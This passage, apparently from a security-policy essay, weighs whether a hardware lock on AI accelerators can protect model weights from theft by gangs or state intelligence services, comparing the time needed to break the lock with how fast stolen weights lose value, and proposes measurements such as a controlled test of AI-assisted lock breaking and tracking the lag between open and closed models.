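The best argument for the lock is that the laboratory work takes a minimum amount of time, however short the weights' half-life becomes. If AI progress keeps accelerating, the weights could be out of date by the time a thief who has to start with a new chip extracts them. This argument is strongest for gangs and for foreign intelligence services that can't get accelerators early.

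The best argument for the attacker is that a state can finish the first break before the model exists. If a repeat break then takes two weeks, the half-life of the model's value would have to fall to one week for the thief to lose three-quarters of that value. When the attacker is a host state or a well-prepared intelligence service, this argument is the stronger one, because nothing in the record of AI progress so far suggests a half-life that short.

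A controlled test could show how much AI shortens the time needed to break the lock for the first time. Two equally skilled teams would attack the same accelerator, one with the best AI tools and one without AI, and both would record desk and laboratory hours separately. If laboratory work took up most of the time even for the team without AI, better AI tools would be less of a threat to the lock.

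Researchers could also keep measuring how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, especially in rare and dangerous skills. A shorter lag would favour the lock, because stolen weights would lose their value sooner. If closed developers automated their research and the lag grew, stolen weights would stay valuable for longer while the tools for stealing them improved.

For automated research, the most useful evidence would be a measurement of how much a developer's best model speeds up a team that has the weights but only a fraction of the developer's computing power. If the speedup were small, a thief would need chips as well as the weights, and export controls on chips might protect the developer's lead better than a lock that takes longer to break.
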